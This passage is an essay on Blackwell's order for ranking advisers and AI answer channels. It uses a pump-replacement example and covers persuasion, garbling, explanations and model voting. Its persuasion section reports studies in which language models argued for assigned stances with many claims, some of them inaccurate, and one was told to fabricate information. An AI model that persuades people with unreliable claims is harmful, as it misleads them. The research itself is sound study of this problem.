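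The frequency of departures is the average of a function that is 0 for posteriors below t and 1 from t upwards. That function jumps, so it isn't convex, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Noise can also make departures less frequent. If the second assistant said "faulty" about 70% of sound pumps, the posterior after "faulty" would be 0.588, and this owner would never replace a pump.

An adviser who doesn't know the owner's threshold t might care about the share of all owners who change their choice. An owner changes their choice when t lies between the prior and the posterior. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is the distance between prior and posterior, so the share of owners who change their choice equals the average distance the answers move a belief. Distance from the prior is a convex function of the posterior, so a source ranked higher in Blackwell's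 order never has a smaller average.

| Channel | Share of pumps replaced at t = 0.6 | Value at t = 0.6 | Departures if thresholds are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals the condition | 50% | 0.20 | 50% |
| "Faulty" about all faulty and 60% of sound pumps | 80% | 0.02 | 20% |
| A | 50% | 0.10 | 30% |
| B | 25% | 0.10 | 25% |
| C (A over the bad line) | 50% | 0.025 | 15% |

The same is true of any population in which thresholds get no rarer as they move away from the prior. It can fail if many owners have thresholds just above the prior. Among owners with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.625, the over-reporting assistant causes departures 80% of the time, while the fully revealing one causes them 50% of the time. So a dominating channel changes more minds in some populations and fewer in others, and an adviser can't tell which without knowing roughly where the thresholds lie.

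### An adviser who designs the channel

Over-reporting of this kind might be deliberate. Suppose a seller of new pumps can find out whether the old pump is faulty, and earns a commission whenever the owner replaces it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced a model of this situation, *Bayesian persuasion*, in 2011. The seller chooses a channel and commits to it before examining the pump. The owner knows the channel's table and updates by Bayes' rule.

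The seller's problem is easier to solve as a choice of posteriors than as a choice of answers. Blackwell showed in 1951 that any distribution of posteriors that averages to even odds comes from some channel, namely one that announces the posterior. So the seller wants to make posteriors of 0.6 or more as likely as possible while keeping the average at 0.5. If their total probability is w, the average is at least 0.6w, so w can't exceed 5/6. The seller reaches this limit by saying "faulty" about every faulty pump and two thirds of the sound ones, which makes the posterior after that answer exactly 0.6. In general, for a threshold above the prior, the limit is the prior divided by the threshold. In the standard example, a regulator thinks a drug has a 1/3 chance of being good and approves it if that probability rises to at least 1/2. The maker can get approval two thirds of the time, compared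 with one third if it ran a test that always revealed the truth.

The owner replaces 83% of the pumps but ends up exactly as well off as if they had ignored the seller. As long as the owner knows the table, no channel can leave them worse off than having no channel, however much its designer wants a sale.

The share of pumps the seller can get the owner to replace depends on what the seller knows. A seller who can examine pumps only as well as A does can offer only garblings of A. They do best by passing on every "faulty" answer and changing half of the "sound" answers to "faulty", and the owner then replaces 75% of the pumps. The maximum is 62.5% with B's examination and 60% with C's.

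The picture of attainable behaviour shows what else the seller can bring about. Let x be the share of faulty pumps that the owner replaces and y the share of sound ones. The owner will follow the advice only if doing so doesn't leave them worse off on average, which at t = 0.6 means 0.4x ≥ 0.6y. With a given source, the seller can therefore bring about any outcome in its parallelogram that lies on or below the line 0.4x = 0.6y. A's parallelogram contains C's, so the seller can bring about every outcome with A that they can with C.

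An adviser whose knowledge dominates another's can add noise to what they know before speaking, so that any recipient gets the same table as from the other adviser and responds in the same way. The converse also holds. Suppose one adviser can match everything a second can bring about, whoever the recipient is. This includes a recipient with nothing at stake, who may as well follow any advice, so an adviser's reach with that recipient is the whole set of attainable behaviour. The first adviser's attainable behaviour must therefore include the second's, and by the theorem the first adviser's knowledge dominates. So Blackwell's order ranks reach exactly, provided that it compares what the advisers know rather than what they choose to say, and that they can commit to a rule for what they say.

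Greater reach does not necessarily benefit the recipient. The owner with t = 0.6 gains 0.025 if someone who knows no more than C passes on C's answers honestly, but gains nothing from the seller who knows everything.

Knowledge has the opposite effect when the recipient has it. Suppose the owner hears A's answer before meeting a seller who knows both the pump's condition and what A said. After "faulty", the owner already intends to replace the pump, so the seller can keep quiet. After "sound", the owner puts the probability of a fault at 0.2, and the seller can raise it to 0.6 at most a third of the time. The seller can now get at most 67% of pumps replaced, down from 83%. A rival who wants the owner to keep old pumps could prevent all replacements without A's answer by saying nothing, but now can't get them below a quarter. Bergemann and Morris proved a general result of this type in 2016,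 which Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) summarise in *Comparison of Oracles*. One information structure is at least as good as another, in a sense that extends garbling to many players, exactly when it leaves a smaller set of possible equilibrium outcomes in every game.

### Several recipients at once

Lagziel and colleagues compare advisers, called oracles, who make public announcements to the players of a game. An oracle can tell some states apart but not others. Before the state is drawn, it announces a rule, possibly a random one, for turning what it knows into announcements. The players also have private knowledge, which stays fixed. One oracle dominates another if, in every game, it can match any rule the other could adopt with a rule of its own that leads to exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. An outcome gives the probability of each combination of state and actions.

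The definition requires the same set of outcomes, not a larger one, because an oracle can't choose which equilibrium the players settle on, and a larger set might include outcomes that are bad for everyone. The definition also leaves out the oracle's own aims. Lagziel and colleagues considered treating oracles as players with aims, but such games tend to have many equilibria, with no obvious one to compare, and the analysis would have to assume that the oracle knows what each player knows.

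In their opening example, two rock bands each choose whether to play in a city today or tomorrow. A storm will come on one of the two days. The storm is also of type 1 or type 2, which doesn't matter to the audience, and the four combinations of day and type are equally likely. The first band has private information from which it could work out the day if it knew the type. The second band always knows the type, and also knows the day if the type is 1.

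One forecaster knows only the day of the storm and, without randomising, can only announce it or say nothing. The other knows the storm's type and, if the type is 2, also the day. This forecaster can also let both bands know the day by announcing everything, or can announce only the type, which tells the first band the day and tells the second band nothing new. The type works like the coin that unscrambled an assistant's answer for the one person who had seen the coin land. In a type 2 storm, announcing only the type lets the first band play on the dry day while the second has to guess, and their expected profits are 1.8 million and 450,000 dollars. When both know the day, both play on the dry day, split the audience and make 1 million dollars each.

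The two forecasters would be equally useful to a single decision maker, because either can reveal the day. In the game, the forecaster who can inform one band without informing the other can produce outcomes that the other forecaster can't. If the forecasters can randomise, neither dominates the other.

The general result depends on what is *common knowledge* among the players, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the players have no common knowledge that narrows down the state, one oracle dominates another if and only if it can tell apart every pair of states that the other can. The "if" direction holds because an oracle that knows more can imitate one that knows less. If the players do have such common knowledge, an oracle can sometimes dominate another without knowing everything the other knows, because the common knowledge makes up for what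 it lacks.

This condition is stricter than Blackwell's and more sensitive to details. If an assistant from another company has C's table, A can imitate that assistant for one owner who knows nothing else, but perhaps not for a group of owners whose own knowledge is related to the assistant's mistakes.

### Without commitment

The seller's 83% depends on a promise to say "sound" about one in three sound pumps. Once the seller finds that a pump is sound, they would rather say "faulty" and earn the commission. If nothing holds them to the promise, the owner should expect them to break it.

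The owner's decision then can't depend on the answer. If one answer led to a replacement more often than another, the seller would always give that answer. So every answer the seller gives must lead to a replacement equally often. That frequency must be zero, because a positive one would require a posterior of at least 0.6 after every answer, and the posteriors average 0.5. The seller's reach is therefore zero, whether the seller knows the pump's condition exactly or knows nothing about it. Blackwell's order still ranks what different sellers know, but a higher rank doesn't let a seller achieve more.

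When an adviser's interests overlap with the recipient's, knowing more can reduce the adviser's influence. Suppose a repair firm earns money from replacements but has to refund unnecessary ones, so it wants a pump replaced whenever the probability of a fault is at least 0.3. The owner wants a replacement only when that probability is at least 0.7. If the firm examines pumps as A does, it puts the probability at either 0.8 or 0.2. The firm has no reason to lie, because both want a replacement at 0.8 and neither does at 0.2. The owner can therefore trust the firm, replaces half the pumps and gains 0.05.

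A second test for the pumps that looked sound clears half of them for certain and leaves the other half with a 0.4 probability of a fault. With this test, the firm's knowledge dominates what it had before. But at 0.4 the firm wants a replacement and the owner doesn't, so the firm also calls those pumps "faulty". "Faulty" then covers three quarters of all pumps, and only two thirds of those are faulty. That is below the owner's threshold, so the owner ignores what the firm says, and both gain and departures fall to zero. The firm would do better if it could show that it had never bought the second test.

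A long record can partly replace a promise. If the seller over-reports up to the limit, 40% of the pumps that the owner with t = 0.6 replaces will turn out to have been sound. An owner who has the old pumps taken apart can check this share and stop buying if it rises above 40%. A seller who expects many more sales therefore has a reason to stick to the rule, while one who will meet each owner only once has much less reason to do so.

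### Influence that does not come from information

Eloquence, flattery, repetition and a trusted voice make no difference to a Bayesian who knows the table, unless they vary with the state. Real recipients can be influenced much more. If a salesperson says "faulty" about every pump and the owner believes it, an owner with t = 0.6 replaces all of them and loses 0.1 per pump, or 1,000 euros. A Bayesian with the same t who knew the table would never replace more than five pumps in six, whatever channel the salesperson designed. An adviser who exceeds that limit must therefore be relying on something other than information the recipient used correctly.

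The best recent evidence on what changes people's opinions comes from experiments with AI systems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Each model argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

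The most effective of eight instructions to the model was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from persuasion research, recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that differences in this number accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

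*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a second team with some of the same members, compared AI with 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the system that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, with messages of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds, instead of 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

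Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims closely predicted the average effect (R² = 0.89). Words that convey conviction or doubt didn't explain the AI's advantage, and neither did the human persuaders' choice between facts and other approaches, such as stories. When the AI had to write short, slow messages, participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each, and how well it understood them about 7 points lower.

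Most of the persuasion seems to come from information, if "information" means the number of checkable claims. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims, because the restriction on the AI changed length, speed and the number of claims together, but the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was. Claims are information in Blackwell's sense only if they would have been different in a different state. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the partner had lied (r = 0.05). In 2025, the most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When told to concentrate on facts, one version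 of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive, though. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in the 2025 experiments to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

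The direction of the shifts is a stronger reason to doubt that participants used the claims as evidence in the way the theorem assumes. The researchers chose each model's stance in advance, and the model would have produced supporting claims whatever the merits of the policy. Someone who knew this would expect such claims and, on average, would end up no more convinced than before. The participants in 2025 moved towards the chosen stance by about 9 points on average. That could be reasonable if they had underestimated the case for each stance, but the list included both left-leaning and right-leaning stances on the same subjects, so underestimation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Attitudes to policies also depend on people's values and don't translate neatly into probabilities.

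Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in 2026 that each claim may add a little influence, that more claims may make it more likely that one of them persuades, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. Taking the number as a sign would be sensible with a human adviser who finds it harder to think of reasons for a bad position than for a good one, because the number of reasons then depends on the state and the recipient can learn from it. If a system can produce 37 claims for any position, a recipient who does the same is interpreting its answers with the table of probabilities for a different source.

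An owner who has met only human mechanics might make this mistake with a pump. Suppose mechanics usually list many symptoms for faulty pumps and few for sound ones, while a machine lists many for every pump. The machine's channel is worthless, but it would still persuade the owner to replace every pump. Blackwell's order can't rank this kind of influence, because the influence depends on both the table that generates the answers and the table the recipient has in mind.

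The effects of the conversations were mostly short-lived. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

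The experiments provide less evidence about trust, because the persuaders were strangers to the participants, who also weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against a friend or a family doctor.

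## Ranking the answer channels of AI systems

The persuasion experiments didn't establish what the AI systems would have said if the facts had been different, so they don't provide the tables needed for a Blackwell comparison. The rows, columns and probabilities of such a table are all harder to specify for a chatbot than for an assistant that calls pumps "faulty" or "sound".

### Rows fine enough for everyone

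The rows must separate any two situations that some recipient would want to treat differently. Otherwise a ranking can fail for that recipient, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, show with an example that works for pumps:

| Condition of the pump | Probability | F says "faulty" | G says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad seal | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
| bad bearing | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
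| sound | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Assistants F and G each call two thirds of the faulty pumps "faulty" and none of the sound ones. Their tables are identical if the only rows are "faulty" and "sound", so anyone who cares only whether the pump is faulty does equally well with either assistant.

A mechanic who services bearings gains 1 by servicing a pump with a bad bearing or leaving a sound pump alone, and nothing either way from a pump with a bad seal, because someone else replaces seals. The mechanic's expected gain is 1/2 with F but only 3/8 with G, no more than from servicing every pump. When G's answer is "faulty", the pump has a bad seal three times out of four.

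If a line swaps one in a hundred of F's answers, G strictly dominates F on the two-row table. The mechanic still expects 0.496 with F and so still prefers it. G also gives about twice as much information about the three conditions as F (0.66 bits against 0.31), but most of the extra information is about seals.

Rauh and colleagues point out that applying the same change to the inputs of two channels preserves their ranking. So if K dominates L on fine rows, it also dominates L after those rows are merged, and an evaluator should start from the finest rows anyone could care about. But pairs of channels become much harder to rank as the number of rows grows, and nobody can list every fact that might matter to the users of a general chatbot. In practice, a ranking can cover only a stated set of questions and the recipients whose concerns those questions capture.

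### Filling in the probabilities

Estimating the probabilities from past cases is easy if the system has two possible answers, but harder if it writes prose, because almost every answer is unique. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) describe the problem in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. When each text occurs only once in the data, an ideal recipient seems to know the state for certain after reading it, so any system looks perfect.

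Their remedy is to group similar texts, estimate the probabilities on one part of the data and check them on the rest. They keep the grouping that gives the ideal recipient the highest score, provided the scores on the two parts differ by less than 0.01.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, estimate a language model's probabilities for a multiple-choice question by asking it the question several times and using a second model to measure how well each reply matches each option. They also calibrate the results, because repetition only shows how consistent the first model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. The calibrated results are still one model's probabilities for one question, whereas a row of the channel's table contains the frequencies of answers over many cases in the same state.

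Grouping answers is a garbling, so a ranking of grouped answers may not hold for the full answers. If K's grouped answers dominate L's full answers, then K's full answers do too. But if the evaluator also groups L's answers, the grouping may discard what made L useful. For example, L might end its reports with a warning about worn seals, while the evaluator records only the verdicts. Even if K's verdicts dominate L's, a reader who gets the full reports might still prefer L.

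### Different people face different channels

Suppose an assistant has A's table when the owner asks a neutral question. When the owner writes that they think the pump is broken, the assistant agrees more readily and says "faulty" for 95% of faulty pumps and 60% of sound ones. If both kinds of owner start from even odds, their posteriors are:

| How the owner asks | Fault probability after "faulty" | Fault probability after "sound" |
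|---|---|---|
| neutrally | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| saying they suspect a fault | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| average table for an even mix of both | 0.69 | 0.17 |

An answer of "faulty" from the agreeable channel is weak evidence, but "sound" is strong evidence because the assistant contradicts the owner only when it has good grounds. The two channels are incomparable. The average table describes neither, and an owner with t = 0.65 who voiced a suspicion and then relied on the average would replace a pump they should have kept. A system that remembers earlier conversations makes this problem worse, because each user's history can change the table.

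Recipients also differ in what they can understand. In Taşkesen's *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026), a learner can use a message only after acquiring its prerequisites, and can't distinguish between messages they can't follow. If an assistant's report mentions "cavitation", an engineer may learn something from it that an owner who doesn't know the word can't. Taşkesen proves that when a learner acquires more concepts, their new channel dominates their old one. Such differences in understanding can therefore produce a ranking, but differences in how people phrase their questions usually won't.

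A chatbot is thus better described as a menu of channels, one for each way of asking. If, for each channel on chatbot B's menu, chatbot A has one that dominates it, then A is at least as useful as B to everyone who can choose their wording well. Real users choose their wording without seeing any tables, so even this wouldn't guarantee that they do at least as well with A.

### Pairs ranked by construction

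The most reliable rankings can be made without a table. If a program changes an answer using only the answer itself and perhaps some coin tosses, the result is a garbling of the original, whatever the states, the wording of the question or the original table. The program could round a stated probability, pass on only "yes" or "no", delete part of the text or replace some answers at random. The original is worth at least as much as the result to every Bayesian recipient who knows both tables and relies on the answer alone.

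The assumption that receivers are Bayesian matters. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers rules for updating beliefs that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way whatever the answer was. Among these, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that it strictly helps in some decision.

Two garblings of the same answers need not be comparable with each other. Suppose a calibrated system states a 90%, 60%, 40% or 10% probability of a fault, each equally often. One program passes on "yes" when the probability is above 50%, and another does so only when it is above 80%.

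| What the owner receives | Value at t = 0.5 | Value at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| the stated probability | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| "yes" if above 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| "yes" if above 80% | 0.100 | 0.025 |

If the company passes on the probability, neither owner loses anything, but whichever cut-off it chooses for "yes", one of them does worse than they would with the probability.

The program must also have no information about the state beyond what the answer contains. A filter that consults the repair records before deleting a sentence can add information. The same requirement applies when a second language model summarises the first one's answer. If the state is the condition of a particular pump, and the second model has no other data on that pump, the summary is a garbling. But if the state is whether this type of pump has a design flaw, the second model's training data may have covered the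 flaw, and a summary that corrects the first model's mistake can be better than the original.

Training can also break the relation. If a company trains a system behind a filter that passes on only the first word, the system may come to put its verdict there. That word is still a garbling of the system's new full answer, but it may be more useful than the first word of its old answers, or even than the old answers in full.

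### New channels that look like garblings

Deleting everything but the verdict from a model's long reply gives a garbling of that reply, but instructing the model to reply in one word produces a new reply, which may differ in more than length. A model that normally writes out its reasoning may reach a different verdict without it, or become more cautious about saying "faulty". If the verdicts in its long replies have A's table and its one-word replies have B's, the owner with t = 0.8 does better with the one-word replies than with those verdicts. Only testing can show whether the short replies are better, worse or incomparable.

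More randomness inside a model can make its answers more informative. Language models choose words at random from a list of probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly they favour the likeliest ones. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives "faulty" a probability of 0.4 when the pump is faulty and 0.1 when it is sound. If faulty and sound pumps are equally common, the answer "faulty" raises the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.8. At the lowest temperature the model always picks its likeliest answer, which is "sound" in both cases, so its answers carry no information about the pump. The more random channel dominates the less random one because the randomness enters before the answer is chosen.

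A third case is withholding detail from the system, as when a hospital strips detail from patient records before an AI system reads them. The pump example shows that the resulting answers need not be a garbling of those the system would have given with the full detail. Suppose that before G examines a pump, someone swaps a faulty pump for a randomly chosen faulty one, or a sound pump for another sound one. G then learns nothing about which part has failed in the original. G's answers about the original pump now have exactly F's table, and the mechanic who services bearings does better with them than with G's answers from a direct examination.

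Rauh and colleagues prove that coarsening the input in this way never raises the mutual information between the answers and the state, whatever the prior. But the answers can still become more useful to someone, because the information that remains may be more relevant to that person's decision. A channel with noise added to its input can't strictly dominate the original, but the original may not dominate it either. An adviser who chose answers to suit the mechanic could ignore the extra detail, whereas G responds to it in a fixed way that happens to serve the mechanic badly.

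### Summaries that hide their sources

Many AI products condense reviews or search results into one answer and omit who said what. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a reader who knows which kind of source each message came from with one who sees only the messages. If both see the same messages, the second reader's channel is a garbling of the first's.

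How much accuracy a reader loses when the sources are hidden depends on how much the sources vary in reliability. Suppose one reviewer in a hundred always knows whether a model of pump is faulty and the others guess at random. A reader who can recognise the experts is almost sure to find one among 300 reviews, and will judge correctly about 97.5% of the time. A reader who sees only the tally is right about 57% of the time, and would need roughly 38,000 reviews to match the first reader.

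The main theorem of Immorlica and colleagues bounds this disadvantage. If the average source is at least a distance ε from being uninformative, a reader who can't see the sources needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as many messages to have a channel that dominates that of a reader who can. An AI summary of very many reviews can therefore be better than a short list of signed reviews. The theorem covers two states and two possible messages, and it assumes that no source is negatively related to the truth. If half the reviewers always told the truth and half always lied, one review from a recognisable source would reveal the truth, but an anonymous tally of any length would reveal nothing.

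### Explanations

Developers often attach an explanation to a prediction, for instance by highlighting the words in a text that influenced it. Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal recipient who already sees the inputs and the prediction. If the explanation is a fixed function of these two, the recipient can calculate it, and a recipient who has all three can ignore it. The bundles with and without the explanation are therefore garblings of each other, so they have the same value in every decision problem. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal recipient who sees all the inputs.

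This recipient knows how every possible input relates to the state. For any X-ray, they would know the probability of disease given that exact image, which no doctor knows. The theorem also assumes that the recipient sees everything the system used. Most people who ask a chatbot a question haven't read the documents it draws on, and they may learn about those documents from its explanation.

Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help people assumes that those people fall short of this ideal. Their reanalysis of two earlier studies suggests that this assumption holds for some tasks. People who had to spot deceptive hotel reviews became 10 percentage points more accurate when shown highlighted words and 8 points more accurate when shown similar examples. Random highlighting, which is worthless to an ideal recipient, still raised their accuracy by 7 points. The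 uncertainty ranges overlap, so there is little reason to credit most of the gain to the choice of highlighted words. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, every kind of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

They also tested explanations of a model's internal workings. The task was to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments, using a list of up to five of the internal features most active on a text. The value to an ideal recipient stopped rising at three features. Another language model, standing in for a human judge, gained 2 points in accuracy from three features and 4 points from five. So the last two features were redundant for an ideal recipient but still useful to this imperfect one.

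### Votes and debates between models

Some systems put a question to several language models and combine their answers by a vote, sometimes after the models debate. Zhang and colleagues treat what each model knows as private information and show that the result of any vote or debate is a garbling of the models' pooled information.

Reporting only the majority vote loses information. Suppose three assistants have A's table and make independent errors. If the owner hears only the majority verdict, "faulty" raises the probability of a fault to about 0.90. If the owner sees all three answers, the probability is 0.98 when all three say "faulty" and 0.80 when one disagrees. At t = 0.9 the three answers are worth 0.022, while the verdict is worth nothing because the probability after "faulty" is just below the threshold.

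The result doesn't rank voting against debate. A vote is a garbling of the models' initial answers, but a debate may not be, because a model can give reasons that reveal information missing from its initial answer. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which debate nevertheless did worse than voting, and sometimes worse than a single model.

The pooled information is also unavailable in practice, since nobody can give a recipient the contents of several models. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the models' probabilities for each option, and report that this beat voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The multiplication is exact only if the models' information is independent given the right answer. If three copies of one model always agree, multiplying their 80% probabilities gives 98%, though together they contain no more information than one copy.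 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping training data makes their estimate overconfident. Their experiments therefore test the approximation more than the theorem.

### The order as a definition of knowledge

Alignment researchers have also used Blackwell's order as a candidate definition of what a system knows. The AI Alignment Forum's *Information Theory* page lists Alex Flint's post *The Blackwell order as a formalization of knowledge*. More narrowly, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) uses a relation called Blackwell coarsening to compare sets of extracted concepts. The formal literature seems thin. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* lists a representative source for each use of Blackwell's theorems in AI, and its source for the informativeness theorem in alignment and safety is an Alignment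 Forum page.

Flint wants to determine what a system knows even if it can't be trusted to answer honestly. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner. It would be alarming if the robot had developed an understanding of human psychology, but much less so if it had only stored recordings from which someone could derive that understanding. Blackwell's order suggests defining knowledge by its usefulness, so that one store of information contains more knowledge than another if it is at least as useful for every goal.

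This definition ranks the vacuum cleaner the wrong way round. If the robot computes its understanding from the recordings, that understanding is a garbling of them, so the recordings rank at least as high. The order assumes a recipient who can calculate without limit, but the two robots differ in how much calculation they have already done. Flint similarly argues that computation can matter more than further evidence for an agent with limited capacity, and he concludes that the formalism helps only a little.

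A commenter on the post raises two further objections. Rauh and colleagues call the example of F and G paradoxical, but the commenter argues that the two rankings cover different sets of tasks, and that the mechanic's task can't be stated if "faulty" and "sound" are the only states. This seems right, and it is why the choice of rows matters so much. The commenter also objects that for any piece of information, one can invent a goal that makes it useful, so considering all goals can't separate relevant information from irrelevant. Restricting the goals or limiting the recipient's computation might help, but the commenter notes that one could change Shannon's measure in the same ways.

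### What a claim about two assistants can rest on

Suppose a company filters an assistant's output, and the filter uses only the original answers. The company can then claim, without data and without knowing who will use either version, that the filtered assistant is less influential than the original. The claim holds if influence means gain or range, but not if it means how often people change their minds. It may also fail for recipients who have other information related to the assistant's errors.

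If different companies built the two assistants, the claim needs estimated tables and a clear margin, like A's over C. Even then, the ranking would apply only to the kind of pump, question wording and assistant versions that the evaluator tested. Nobody has such tables for an assistant that writes long answers about everything, and it would be hard to show that it ranks above or below a rival for every recipient.

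Disproving the claim is much easier, since one counterexample is enough. A company can also make a weaker claim. It might bound how much any recipient could lose by switching, as in the comparison of language models as forecasters, or limit the claim to a particular group, such as owners who act only when a fault is very likely. A persuasion trial supports a different kind of claim, about how far particular people's opinions moved on particular issues.
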